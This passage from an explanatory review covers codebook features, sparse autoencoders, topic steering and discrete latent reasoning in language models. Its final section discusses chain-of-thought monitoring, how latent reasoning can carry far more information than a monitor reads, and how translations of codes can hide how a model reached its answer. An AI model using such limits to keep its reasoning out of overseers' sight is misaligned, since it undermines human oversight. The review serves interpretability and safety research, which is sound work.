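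To test whether the model uses these codes, the researchers ran the swap mentioned in the first section. While the model read a sequence, they replaced the active state codes in the MLP layers with the codes for a different state and let the model compute its prediction. They then measured the distance between the resulting probabilities and those for the new state, relative to the distance without a swap, and averaged it over 500 random pairs. Swapping the state codes in the MLP layers removed most of the distance, and swapping the codes for a state plus a digit removed almost all of it. A swap in just one MLP layer, or in all the attention layers, had a much smaller effect. The model evidently stores the state in several layers at once, so editing only one leaves the other copies in place.

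The swap is the paper's strongest result, but it comes from the least capable model in the table, which broke the machine's rules in more than a third of its transitions. The version with codebooks only on the attention heads was nearly as accurate as the original, but it has no codes in the MLPs, where the analyzed model keeps the state. Accuracy returned with 128 active codes, but a state would then correspond to some part of a sum of 128 vectors. The paper doesn't report a swap in that model, so it is unclear whether a model can have both clean codes and full accuracy on this task.

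### What codebooks cost a language model

For natural text, Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained one-layer model with 21 million parameters on simple children's stories and a pretrained 24-layer model with 410 million parameters on Wikipedia articles. The table gives the larger model's accuracy at predicting the next token.

| Version | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|
| No codebooks | 50.52% |
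| Attention heads, k = 64 | 48.44% |
| Attention heads, k = 8 | 46.68% |
| MLPs, 16 small codebooks per layer, k = 64 | 48.46% |
| MLPs, one codebook per layer, k = 100 | 42.47% |
| Smaller model (160 million parameters), no codebooks | 46.75% |

With eight codes per attention head, the model was about as accurate as an ordinary model less than half its size. Its accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points, or 7.6% of the original accuracy, so the claim of "less than 5%" holds here only in percentage points. MLPs were harder to quantize. Splitting their output into 16 pieces with a codebook each helped, but required many more active codes. The children's story model lost little or no accuracy, scoring 59.27% without codebooks, 57.91% with codebooks on the attention heads, and 59.47% with one on the MLP.

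The codebooks also slow the model down, because it has to compare every activation with thousands of codes. The 410-million-parameter version produced about half as many tokens per second as the original, even with a fast search library.

Some codes in the larger model respond to months that follow a preposition, to names that start with B, or to units of area. The story model has codes for fighting, fire and negative emotions. The researchers wrote search patterns for some of these features and used them to compare the codes with the best-matching neurons. The codes' average precision was over 30% higher. However, the researchers had picked codes that looked interpretable before writing patterns to fit them, which they acknowledge may favor the codes somewhat. The comparison shows that some codes are much more precise than any neuron, but not what share of codes are.

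### Steering by switching on topic codes

To find codes for topics, the researchers first selected codes that were active on more than half of the tokens in some passage. They then checked other text where these codes were active and kept the ones that consistently went with one topic. They found 18 codes for football, spread over eight attention heads.

They steered the model with eight codes per head. At every token of the prompt and output, they activated the topic codes in the codebooks that contained them. In the milder version, a topic code replaced the selected code least similar to the activation. In the stronger version, copies of one topic code replaced all eight selected codes. The table shows the percentage of outputs that mentioned the topic.

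| Topic | No steering | One code replaced | All eight replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video game | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Movie | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Song | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

With the football codes on, a passage that began with a war continued with American football in 1946. In the story model, the milder version alone raised mentions of dragons from 2.5% to 65% and of fire from 2.5% to 100%. The topic often appeared only many words into the text, where it fitted. In the 2024 conference version of the paper, Tamkin and colleagues report that they could also steer the gender of pronouns.

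The effects are large, but the scoring was crude. A program counted an output as a success if it contained a word from a short list. The list for football included "goal", "player" and "league". The list for video games had only "game", which a report on a football match would also contain. The paper's example of a story about fire mentions a boy who felt like a fireman. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 outputs per condition. The researchers did not score how well the steered text read, and they describe the small model's stories as often incoherent. They also didn't compare topic codes with other ways of steering, or with asking for the topic in the prompt.

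### Codes, SAE features and steering vectors

Two weeks before codebook features appeared, a team at the AI company Anthropic that also included Tamkin published a different answer to superposition. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted features from a one-layer transformer with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). For an activation x, an SAE computes

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc) and x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec.

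Here z contains a strength for each of many features, and σ sets most of these strengths to zero or near zero. Each row of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a sum of these directions, each weighted by its feature's strength. Training makes x̂ resemble x while keeping few features active.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe how to steer with such a feature. The program records the reconstruction error x − x̂, sets the feature's strength to a chosen value α, decodes the result and adds the error back. Everything except the chosen feature cancels out, so the edit adds (α − z_f) times the feature's direction to the activation, where z_f is the feature's original strength. If the original strength was 2 and α is 5, the model receives its original activation plus three times the direction. Using a steering vector is simpler, because the user picks a vector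 and a multiplier and adds their product to the activation, regardless of what is already there.

With codebook features, the user doesn't have to choose a strength, because each code is either on or off. The user still decides how many codes to replace. For each feature, by contrast, Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 values of the strength α and selected the best one.

Tamkin and colleagues argue that an on-off code is also easier to interpret. If a feature has a strength of 0.52, a reader can't tell whether the model is unsure that the feature is present or sure that it is weakly present. One direction can even represent several features. If a later layer applies softmax to x, 2x − 1 and 5x − 7, the first output is largest when x is below 1, the second when x is between 1 and 2, and the third when x is above 2, so low, medium and high strengths can mean three different things. Early SAEs also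 left many features slightly active, and a network might pass information through these small values unnoticed. Later designs prevented this. The TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths and sets all others to zero (*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025), but the remaining strengths are still continuous.

SAEs have two advantages over codebooks. They describe the model people actually use, while codebook training produces a new and usually less accurate model. They can also express degrees, such as mildly or strongly positive sentiment, with one feature, while a codebook needs several codes, or one code for each level. With either method, a single code or direction may stand for several features, or a feature may correspond to a combination of codes or directions.

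In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tested whether features are easier to interpret when they can only be on or off. They trained SAEs and related networks on frozen language models, forcing each feature's strength to be 0 or 1. Another language model wrote an explanation of each feature and then used it to predict where the feature would be active. On a model with 135 million parameters, binary features scored as well as or better than continuous ones when every feature counted equally, but often slightly lower when features were weighted by how often they were active. Some binary features were active on more than half of all tokens and had no recognizable meaning, while no continuous feature in the same layer was active on more than a tenth. Quirke and colleagues suspect that information once held in weak activations had moved into these frequently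 active features. In a single run on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, binary features did better by both measures but reconstructed activations less accurately, and the researchers advise against them for most purposes.

This result weakens the argument that on-off codes are inherently clearer, since a feature that no longer varies in strength can instead be ambiguous because it is active so often. Codebooks also have a few codes that are active extremely often. But Quirke and colleagues left the language model unchanged, whereas codebook training lets the model adapt to the codes, so their result applies only indirectly to codebooks.

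*AxBench* (2025) is a stricter benchmark for steering. A language model rates each steered response from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. A response that is full of football but ignores the instruction therefore scores 0. Prompting did best, ahead of all the internal methods, and SAEs did worse than simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen later used labeled data to choose SAE features, which brought SAEs close to LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices, but prompting remained ahead. The 2023 football result would need this kind of test before codes could be ranked against other steering methods.

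### What the codes leave out

The steered language model had codebooks only on its attention heads, so a log of the active codes would miss whatever its 24 MLPs contributed. The steering results show that attention codes are enough to change the topic, but not that they contain all the model's information about it.

Even the quantized part doesn't stay discrete for long, because the model projects the code vectors and adds them to the residual stream. With 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and 8 active codes per head, it adds 3,072 code vectors for each token. The next layer receives only the sum of everything added so far, not the individual codes. Features can overlap in this sum as they do in an ordinary model, so codebooks reduce superposition where they are applied but not between those points.

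Codes also don't always activate on the relevant word. In the story model, a code for fighting was active on "the" but not on the word "quarrel" next to it. The researchers suspect that the model stores information at neighboring tokens and retrieves it later through attention. Someone trying to tell what a passage is about can allow for this by checking the codes across the whole passage, but it is a bigger problem for a filter that acts on the code at a single word.

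Tamkin and colleagues could interpret most of the codes in the one-layer model, but many in the 24-layer model looked uninterpretable at a glance. They left open whether closer study or better training would help. Later tests, covered in the next section, have found further problems with assigning meanings to codes.

### Larger models since 2023

The 410-million-parameter model still appears to be the largest with codebook features. One obstacle to using them in larger models is the size of the codebooks. Each of the model's 384 attention heads has 10,000 codes of 64 numbers, which adds up to about 246 million numbers, or 60% of the model's own parameter count. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, which presents its method as a more efficient relative of codebook features, describes a similar problem in larger models. Adding an ordinary wide bottleneck to every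 layer would increase a model from 1.3 billion parameters to between 4.5 and 14.2 billion.

The parity model computes each vector from its index instead of storing it. Every coordinate is +1/√d or −1/√d, where d is the length of the vector. The sign depends on whether a fixed selection of the index's binary digits contains an even or odd number of 1s. For vectors of 2,048 numbers, the dot product of any two has an absolute value of at most about 0.04, so they are nearly at right angles. The parity researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model this way, but they estimate that it takes 8 to 14 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same quality. The model multiplies each vector by a continuous strength, so its features are not codes in the 2023 sense.

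Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, do without a separate dictionary. They train a transformer in which all layers but the last two keep only the 64 largest of the up to 2,048 numbers in their hidden vector and set the rest to zero. Individual neurons are easier to interpret as a result, and amplifying one that responds to "work" makes the model write about work. In the largest model, however, accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell from 64% to 33%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. This drop casts doubt on the paper's conclusion that the restriction does no material damage.

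*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest model of this general kind, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. A bottleneck between its transformer layers and its output expresses the final vector as a combination of concepts, plus a remainder for what the concepts don't cover. The developers built the library of over 33,000 concepts beforehand from millions of documents, whereas codebook features emerge during training without labels. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller test models, the penalty for adding the bottleneck did not grow with scale. Each concept is a direction that a user can amplify or suppress by degrees. The approaches that have grown beyond 410 million parameters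 thus still train interpretability into the model, but no longer use on-off codes.

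## Tests of whether codes have meanings, 2024 to 2026

Tamkin and colleagues chose to test codes whose meanings already looked clear, so their results don't show whether a typical code has a meaning. Anyone who wants to read a log of codes needs to know whether it does.

A meaningful code has to meet three requirements: the inputs that select it share something a person can name, it stands for one thing rather than several, and changing it changes the network's behavior in a way that matches its name. A code can meet one requirement and fail another. For example, a game-playing network might select a certain code whenever a cow is on the screen. If the later layers don't use that code, it detects cows reliably but doesn't help explain the agent's actions.

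### The codes of a game-playing agent

In *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) examined nearly all the codes of IRIS, an agent that learns a world model (a network that predicts how its environment will change). IRIS encodes each screen as a set of vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest of 512 codes. A decoder rebuilds the screen from these codes, and a transformer learns to predict what happens next. The researchers trained an unmodified IRIS on Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, then recorded 127,434 transitions from one screen to the next over 714 episodes.

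The researchers used Grad-CAM, which scores image regions using a network's activations and gradients, to find which part of a screen each code depended on. For each code selected on a screen, they masked out all the other codes and produced one heatmap. They discarded the 90% of heatmaps in which every value was zero. This left 205,231 heatmaps covering 477 codes, with an average of fewer than two heatmaps per screen.

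They cropped the screens to the highlighted regions and used a ResNet-50 trained on photographs to turn each crop into a vector. For each code, they averaged these vectors and measured the cosine similarity of each vector to the average. They did the same with randomly chosen crops for comparison.

For most codes, the crops were hardly more similar than random ones. A handful were more consistent and mostly highlighted stone, grass, water or the numbers in the player's inventory, but even these had some crops that didn't fit. The researchers also plotted the ten most consistent codes with at least 500 crops each. Only a few formed tight clusters, and some formed more than one. The 500-crop minimum excludes rare codes, which can score well by accident. A code with a single crop, for example, would match its own average perfectly.

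The meaning might also lie in combinations of codes, so Eaton and colleagues looked at the pairs that occurred together most often. The crops for the top two pairs were very consistent. But each of these pairs appeared in only about 0.1% of screens, and one occurred only in a single episode, where successive screens look alike anyway.

### Why reconstruction doesn't produce meanings

Eaton and colleagues suggest that the training objective is responsible. IRIS learns to rebuild the whole screen from all its codes together, and this objective does not reward it for giving each object its own code. Its encoder is also deep enough for every vector to contain information from the entire screen.

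For example, suppose a screen may contain a cow, a tree, both or neither, and the network describes it with two codes, each either A or B. In one scheme, which is readable, the first code is A if there is a cow, and the second is A if there is a tree. In a second scheme, the first code still indicates the cow, but the second is A if the cow and the tree are both present or both absent. The decoder can rebuild all four screens perfectly under either scheme, so the reconstruction loss doesn't favor the readable one. Under the second scheme, though, a reader can learn nothing about the tree from the second code without also knowing the first.

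The study's measurements could have missed some meanings. The researchers had to discard nine out of ten heatmaps, and an empty heatmap may reflect a failure of Grad-CAM rather than a code with no role. A network trained on photographs may also be unable to distinguish the objects in a blocky video game. If it can't tell a cow from a tree, even a code that perfectly represented cows would score about the same as random crops. But the crops themselves support the conclusion, because most of the random samples the researchers viewed from individual codes contained a mixture of things.

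Eaton and colleagues did not swap codes to see whether the predictions changed, so their study provides little evidence of how the codes affect behavior. They studied one agent in one game, which is enough to refute the idea that quantization always makes a network interpretable, but not to support their broader suggestion that quantization may be fundamentally insufficient.

### One small codebook for each number

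Other researchers have tried to make meaningful codes more likely by adding structure. In *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023) worked on disentanglement, which means representing each independent property of the data separately, such as the shape, size and color of simple objects in pictures.

The autoencoder QLAE gives each number in its middle layer a separate codebook of ten learned values and rounds the number to the nearest one. This resembles finite scalar quantization, except that the network learns the levels. With two numbers and five values each, for example, there are 25 possible codes, and changing one learned value changes the five codes that contain it. The decoder therefore receives each value in many combinations, which encourages it to treat that value the same way each time.

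In the cow-and-tree example, this structure alone would still allow the unreadable scheme. Hsu and colleagues therefore added unusually strong weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. They conjecture that the simplest mapping from codes to images is close to the way the images were generated. Under the unreadable scheme, the decoder has to combine two codes to draw a tree only when it should, which is more complicated than using one.

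They measured modularity, the extent to which each number carries information about only one property. For each number, they computed how much knowing it reduces uncertainty about each property, then divided the largest reduction by the sum of all the reductions. They rescaled the result so that 0 means the number is equally informative about every property and 1 means it is informative about only one. With two properties and reductions of 0.8 and 0.2, the ratio is 0.8 and the score is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The table shows average scores on four image collections. Shapes3D contains simple rendered objects, MPI3D contains photographs of a real robot arm, and the other two contain more complex rendered scenes.

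| Method | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| β-VAE, an earlier disentanglement method | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| QLAE | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| QLAE with one shared codebook | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| QLAE without weight decay | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

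Without weight decay, QLAE was only slightly better than a VQ-VAE, so its advantage depends on combining the two changes. Weight decay also helped the VQ-VAE, which then scored higher than QLAE on Falcor3D, at 0.74.

To see what each number controls, the researchers also encoded an image, changed one number and decoded the result. On Isaac3D, this usually changed only one property of the scene, and occasionally two. QLAE's numbers thus come close to meeting all three requirements on these images.

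The benchmarks suit the method, however, because their images come from a short list of independent properties, each with a limited number of possible values, and QLAE represents images the same way. Hsu and colleagues raise this concern and say they don't understand why the method works as well as it does. A Crafter screen can contain any number of objects in different places and has no such short list of properties, so these results don't show that QLAE's structure would have made IRIS's codes readable.

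### A code for each word

In *Improving Semantic Control in Discrete Latent Spaces with Transformer Quantized Variational Autoencoders*, Zhang, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) added structure by tying each code to a token. Their model, T5VQVAE, puts a codebook of 10,000 codes between the encoder and decoder of the language model T5. The quantizer replaces the encoder's vector for each token with the nearest code, and the decoder receives only these codes as information about the input.

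The researchers trained the model to reproduce short scientific explanations, such as "an animal requires warmth in cold environments". It reached a BLEU score of 0.82, compared with 0.68 for the best version of Optimus, an earlier model that compresses each sentence into one continuous vector. The improvement may come more from using a separate vector for each token than from quantization.

To see how closely the codes follow words, the researchers counted how many codes each word had in a given grammatical role. "Animal" had three or four, "not" had two, and the verb "is" had 24. This shows that a given word usually leads to one of a few codes. Reading a code requires knowing how many different words share it, which the researchers do not report.

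They also tested how smoothly the model can turn one sentence into another by changing its codes step by step. Their score divides the direct distance in meaning between the two sentences by the total distance covered by the steps. If the direct distance is 2 and the steps add up to 4, the score is 0.5. Over 100 pairs of sentences, T5VQVAE averaged 0.65 and Optimus 0.22. But Optimus moved along a straight line between two vectors, while T5VQVAE picked codes at each step that were close to both the previous code and the target, which probably helps to avoid detours.

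One experiment used codes to draw conclusions. The researchers started with the premises "a shark is a kind of fish" and "a fish is a kind of aquatic animal". They replaced the codes for "fish" in the second premise with the codes for "shark", and the decoder wrote "a shark is a kind of aquatic animal". Replacing the word in the text would give the same result, but in another example the decoder also adjusted the grammar, changing "movement for energy" to "transfer of energy" after the researchers swapped the verb's codes.

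Zhang and colleagues call this behavior "quasi-symbolic", a description that *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) repeats. The evidence is a few examples in which a person chose which codes to swap. When the researchers trained the model to draw conclusions by itself, changing the code for a single word no longer had a predictable effect. They infer that the encoder had already drawn the conclusion before the codebook was applied, so the code at a word's position no longer stood for that word alone. The codebook also made the model worse at the task, with a BLEU score of 0.46 compared with 0.57 for ordinary T5.

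### Reading a frozen language model through 400 codes

QLAE and T5VQVAE compute with their codes, whereas *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (VQLC) uses its codebook only to read out the representations of a frozen language model. It learns 400 codes for the model's last layer. After training, it averages the encoded vectors that share a code and treats the average as the direction of a concept. For a Qwen model processing news articles, one code grouped the names of baseball players, another the names of English football clubs, and another terms such as "GDP" and "earnings".

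Ordinary clustering can produce groups similar to VQLC's, so the researchers compared VQLC with K-Means and hierarchical clustering. K-Means works much like the 1980 algorithm of Linde, Buzo and Gray. Hierarchical clustering repeatedly merges the most similar groups. It compares every pair of tokens, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of tokens.

To test whether a concept matters to the model, they removed its direction v from the vector h that the model uses for its prediction:

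h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v.

If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). They then measured how much the model's confidence in its answer changed. The table gives the average change over three tasks: judging movie reviews, detecting toxic comments and sorting news articles. The last column shows the peak memory each method used in a separate test with up to 500,000 tokens.

| Method | RoBERTa | BERT | LLaMA-2-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Peak memory |
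|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQLC | 0.562 | 0.574 | 0.070 | 0.151 | 2.5 GB |
| K-Means | 0.567 | 0.498 | 0.028 | 0.141 | 17.5 GB |
| Hierarchical clustering | 0.562 | 0.577 | 0.049 | 0.142 | 229 GB at 200,000 tokens, then failed |

VQLC had the largest effect in seven of the twelve combinations of task and model, and K-Means in the other five. Most of the differences are small. VQLC's advantage is clearest on LLaMA, but removing a concept there changed the model's confidence very little with any method. VQLC uses less memory than hierarchical clustering. It also uses less than K-Means, but much of that saving comes from processing the tokens in small batches, which K-Means can also do.

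Three language models then ranked the methods by how well their concepts explained individual predictions. VQLC had the best average rank in eight of the twelve combinations, hierarchical clustering in three and K-Means in one, which was LLaMA on news articles. There the judges ranked the K-Means concepts far ahead of the others (1.19 on average, compared with 2.08 for VQLC), although removing them had the smallest effect on LLaMA's predictions. An explanation can therefore rank well without describing what the model relies on. The judges also agreed least with one another on this combination.

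The researchers also compared VQLC with SAEs on newer models. They assigned each token to its strongest SAE feature and averaged the activations in each group to get a direction. On a Qwen model, removing VQLC's concepts changed the model's confidence by 0.30 to 0.44, and removing the SAE directions changed it by 0.06 to 0.34. Setting SAE features directly to zero sometimes had more effect than removing VQLC's concepts. With the five strongest features at zero, the change on toxic comments was 0.33, compared with 0.30 for VQLC. On a Gemma model reading news, a single SAE feature had more effect than a VQLC concept (0.20 compared with 0.18). VQLC also had the advantage of learning its codes from each task's training texts, whereas the SAEs were general-purpose ones that other teams had already trained.

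### Codes that link two layers

A feature that one layer adds to the residual stream also shows up in later layers. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, by Garg, Yu and colleagues, describes CLVQ-VAE, which is meant to capture such a feature once by using codes to predict a higher layer from a lower one. For RoBERTa, it quantizes the activations of layer 8 with a codebook of 400 codes, and a small transformer reconstructs the activations of layer 12 from those codes. During training, the quantizer picks randomly among the five nearest codes, favoring closer ones, to keep more codes in use.

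The small transformer also receives the vectors from before the quantizer. The researchers intend these vectors to supply fine detail so that the codes can specialize in broader concepts. But the codes then don't have to contain everything needed for the reconstruction, and some of what the model represents may bypass them.

Garg and colleagues tested the codes by removing a code's direction from a sentence's vector and measuring the accuracy of a separate classifier trained on such vectors. Removing CLVQ-VAE's directions lowered accuracy most in five of twelve settings. Ordinary clustering had the largest effect in three, a codebook for a single layer in two, and two kinds of SAE in one each. In eight of nine settings, removing the direction of the selected code lowered accuracy more than removing the direction of another code in use, so the effect is at least partly specific to the code.

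The most dramatic result was for RoBERTa on movie reviews, where accuracy fell from 88% to 6%. The reviews are either positive or negative, so a classifier that had lost the relevant information would still be right about half the time. The edit therefore reversed most of the classifier's answers. The classifier clearly depends on the removed direction, but the test does not show that removing it erased a concept, or that RoBERTa itself would have changed its answers. The single-layer codebook had almost the same effect, so linking two layers added little here.

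Many of the codes reflect both the word and the model's classification of the text. "Entertainment" was assigned to a code with 91% of its tokens from negative reviews when it appeared in a negative review, and to one with 97% from positive reviews when it appeared in a positive review. Most codes were more mixed. For RoBERTa on movie reviews, an average of 69% of a code's tokens came from its more common class, compared with 50% for random assignment.

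In the same study, fourteen people saw word clouds made from the tokens that shared a code, without the review itself, and guessed whether the model had judged the review positive or negative. They were right 78% of the time with CLVQ-VAE and 54% with hierarchical clustering, compared with 50% expected by chance. Each method was tested with 266 guesses but only 19 reviews, and participants usually gave the same answer for a given word cloud. The result is therefore closer to 15 of 19 reviews correct for CLVQ-VAE and 10 of 19 for hierarchical clustering, which is encouraging but weak evidence. It also shows only that people could recognize the model's overall verdict from the codes, which is much easier than identifying a specific concept.

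Interpretability research has become less focused on complete inventories of a model's parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that the team at Anthropic had shifted toward work likely to help AI safety within 18 months, such as detecting misbehavior that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the company's newer tools, which turns an activation into a written description and reconstructs the activation from that text. The bottleneck therefore consists of words people already understand. However, the tool's training, like that of IRIS's codebook, rewards reconstruction and not accurate descriptions.

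## Reasoning in discrete latent tokens, 2025 to 2026

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text improves the answers, and a monitor, often another language model, can read it for signs that the model intends to misbehave. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend this kind of monitoring alongside other safety methods. They warn that it misses some misbehavior and that developers could lose the ability to monitor models this way because of how they build and train them.

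The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties monitors depend on are weakening, although other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could only solve ones that would take at most 6 minutes.

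In latent reasoning, a model reasons without writing out its steps. In a well-known version called Coconut, the model feeds the vector from its last layer back in as the next input, repeats this for several steps, and then writes its answer. This saves time because a few vectors can replace a hundred or more tokens.

When a model reasons in writing, its vocabulary serves as a kind of codebook. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in models that use the same vectors to read and write tokens. To pick the most likely next token, such a model finds the token vector that best matches its last-layer vector, then uses that token vector as its next input. Each written step thus quantizes the last-layer vector, whereas latent reasoning omits this quantization.

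### Bits per reasoning step

*What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026) gives upper bounds on the information that text tokens and latent steps can carry. N tokens from a vocabulary of V words or word pieces carry at most N·log₂ V bits. If each latent step has g vectors of d coordinates, and each coordinate reliably holds B bits, then T steps carry at most T·g·d·B bits.

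A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most about 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 coordinates with one usable bit each carries up to 4,096 bits, as much as about 241 tokens. A monitor that reads every word of a written solution may therefore have access to much less information than latent reasoning can carry.

These bounds don't measure how much of the capacity a model uses, or for what. Real text carries far less than 17 bits per token because grammar and meaning constrain it, and Chen and colleagues warn that latent vectors may hold noise or accidental correlations. In their experiments with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the vectors' larger capacity didn't produce better answers. On grade-school math problems, the model got 43.1% right with written reasoning and 18.7% with none. Latent reasoning reached 18.3% when the researchers trained it on final answers alone. The best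 latent version, which also learned to make the written steps recoverable from its vectors, reached 39.1%.

The bounds also leave out the attention cache. In written reasoning, the cache still holds continuous keys and values for every earlier token, and later steps can read them. But only the token carries information from the last layer back to the first, so a calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can perform in one pass has to go through the tokens. A shorter calculation need not appear in them.

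### Do the latent vectors hold the reasoning?

If a model's latent vectors don't contribute to its answers, translating them into words won't explain those answers. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the vectors contribute by swapping the reasoning between questions. They trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to reason either in writing or with five Coconut-style latent vectors, and gave them multiple-choice questions.

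Giving the model written reasoning from a different question lowered its accuracy by 19 to 50 percentage points and changed 53% to 75% of its answers. Giving it latent vectors from a different question lowered accuracy by at most 3.4 points and changed 8% to 23% of answers. The researchers conclude that the latent vectors act as placeholders and that the model does most of its reasoning elsewhere.

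Chang, Bai and colleagues conclude the opposite, that latent vectors are faithful, compressed versions of the reasoning steps. A simple linear map turned their models' latent vectors into close matches for the vectors of written steps. Small edits meant to push a latent vector toward a particular answer changed 21% to 24% of answers. But removing all the latent vectors changed only 10.7%, and transplanting them from another problem changed 2.5%, compared with 95% for written reasoning. These results show that the latent vectors contain information about the steps and that edits can use it to change answers, but they provide much less evidence that the model normally relies on it.

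The kind of task may explain part of the disagreement. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, found that matching latent vectors against the vocabulary often recovers the expected reasoning steps. Their method is specific to math, where a problem usually requires certain intermediate numbers, while multiple-choice questions about general knowledge have no such fixed steps.

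### From written solutions to 10,000 codes

Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR) puts a quantizer back into latent reasoning, with learned codes in place of words. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, argue that continuous vectors are hard to train because, unlike words, they give the model no definite target at each step. They build the codes from written solutions in four steps:

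1. A program draws the solution as text in a square image, up to 1,024 pixels wide.
2. An encoder from DeepSeek-OCR2, a system for reading text in images, turns an image L pixels wide into (L/64)² vectors. An image 192 pixels wide gives nine vectors, and the largest gives 256.
3. A quantizer replaces each vector with the nearest of 10,000 codes.
4. A decoder reconstructs the written solution from the codes.

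The researchers trained these parts together on about a million math solutions, using the straight-through estimator and the two codebook losses of the VQ-VAE. To prevent codebook collapse, they initialized the codes at cluster centers and added random noise to each vector before choosing its code. During the first pass through the data, the decoder also received the unquantized vectors, at a weight that gradually fell to zero.

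They then added the 10,000 codes to a language model's vocabulary. In the first of three training stages, they froze the model and trained only the layers connecting it to the codes, using sequences of codes followed by the matching text. In the second, they trained the whole model to read a problem, produce the codes for its solution and then write the answer. From then on, the model needed no image because it generated the codes itself, one after another, as it would words.

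The third stage was reinforcement learning. The model tried each problem 32 times and was rewarded mainly for correct answers, with a small reward for using the right format. The decoder also translated the codes into text, and a frozen language model tried to answer the problem using this text. If it succeeded, the codes earned a further reward.

The table shows results for a model with 4 billion parameters. RoT is an earlier method that also learns from images of text but reasons in continuous vectors. The average covers four sets of word problems, including the two shown.

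| Method | Grade-school problems | Same problems with larger numbers | Average of four sets | Average reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 26.2% | 9.5% | 47.8% | 0 |
| RoT | 37.8% | 14.1% | 55.4% | 32 vectors |
| DLR before reinforcement learning | 48.0% | 14.7% | 57.3% | 5.2 codes |
| DLR | 63.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% | 5.4 codes |
| Written reasoning | 81.2% | 53.4% | 79.3% | 108 tokens |

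DLR shortened the reasoning about twentyfold and was more accurate than the continuous methods, but much less accurate than written reasoning. On harder competition problems, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 54.0% using about 30 codes and 69.4% using 311 written tokens. The written versions were not trained with reinforcement learning, so the real gap may be larger.

Much of the lead over RoT also came from reinforcement learning, which is easier to apply to codes because the model assigns each one an explicit probability. The choice of image encoder mattered too. When Chang, Liu and colleagues used the language model's own image encoder, DLR with 31 codes averaged 54.2% before reinforcement learning. RoT did about as well with 32 continuous vectors, so making the vectors discrete may not have improved accuracy by itself.

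A code from a list of 10,000 carries at most 13.3 bits. The 6.5 codes that DLR used on an average grade-school problem carry at most about 86 bits, far less than one continuous vector could hold and less than a tenth of the limit for a written solution. A single seven-digit number takes about 23 bits, so this limit may be one reason DLR did so much worse than written reasoning on problems with large numbers.

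*Token Assorted* (2025) trained models on a mixture of words and codes before DLR appeared, although Chang, Liu and colleagues describe DLR as the first discrete latent reasoning framework. The VQ-VAE in *Token Assorted* mapped each block of 16 reasoning tokens to one of 1,024 codes. During training, codes replaced a random number of blocks at the start of each solution, and the rest stayed as readable text.

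### Translating the codes back into words

The evidence that DLR's codes are interpretable is six solutions that the decoder translated back into text. In one, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week. The translation correctly multiplies 3 by 60 and then by 3 to get 540, but it changes meters to miles. Another gives the right amounts for a worker's regular pay and overtime but changes her name from Eliza to Ethan. Such mistakes matter little to a reader who only wants to follow the arithmetic.

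In a third, more troubling example, the model must work out how many years a lemon tree takes to make a profit. The tree costs $90 to plant and grows 2,256,855 lemons a year, which sell for $1.50 each. The translation multiplies $90 by $1.50 to get $135, multiplies that by 12 and stops. The model's answer, one year, is correct but doesn't follow from this text. Chang, Liu and colleagues attribute the wrong numbers to noise in the reconstruction. Alternatively, the model may have found the answer another way, without the codes ever containing the right calculation. A monitor that has access only to the translation can't distinguish between these explanations.

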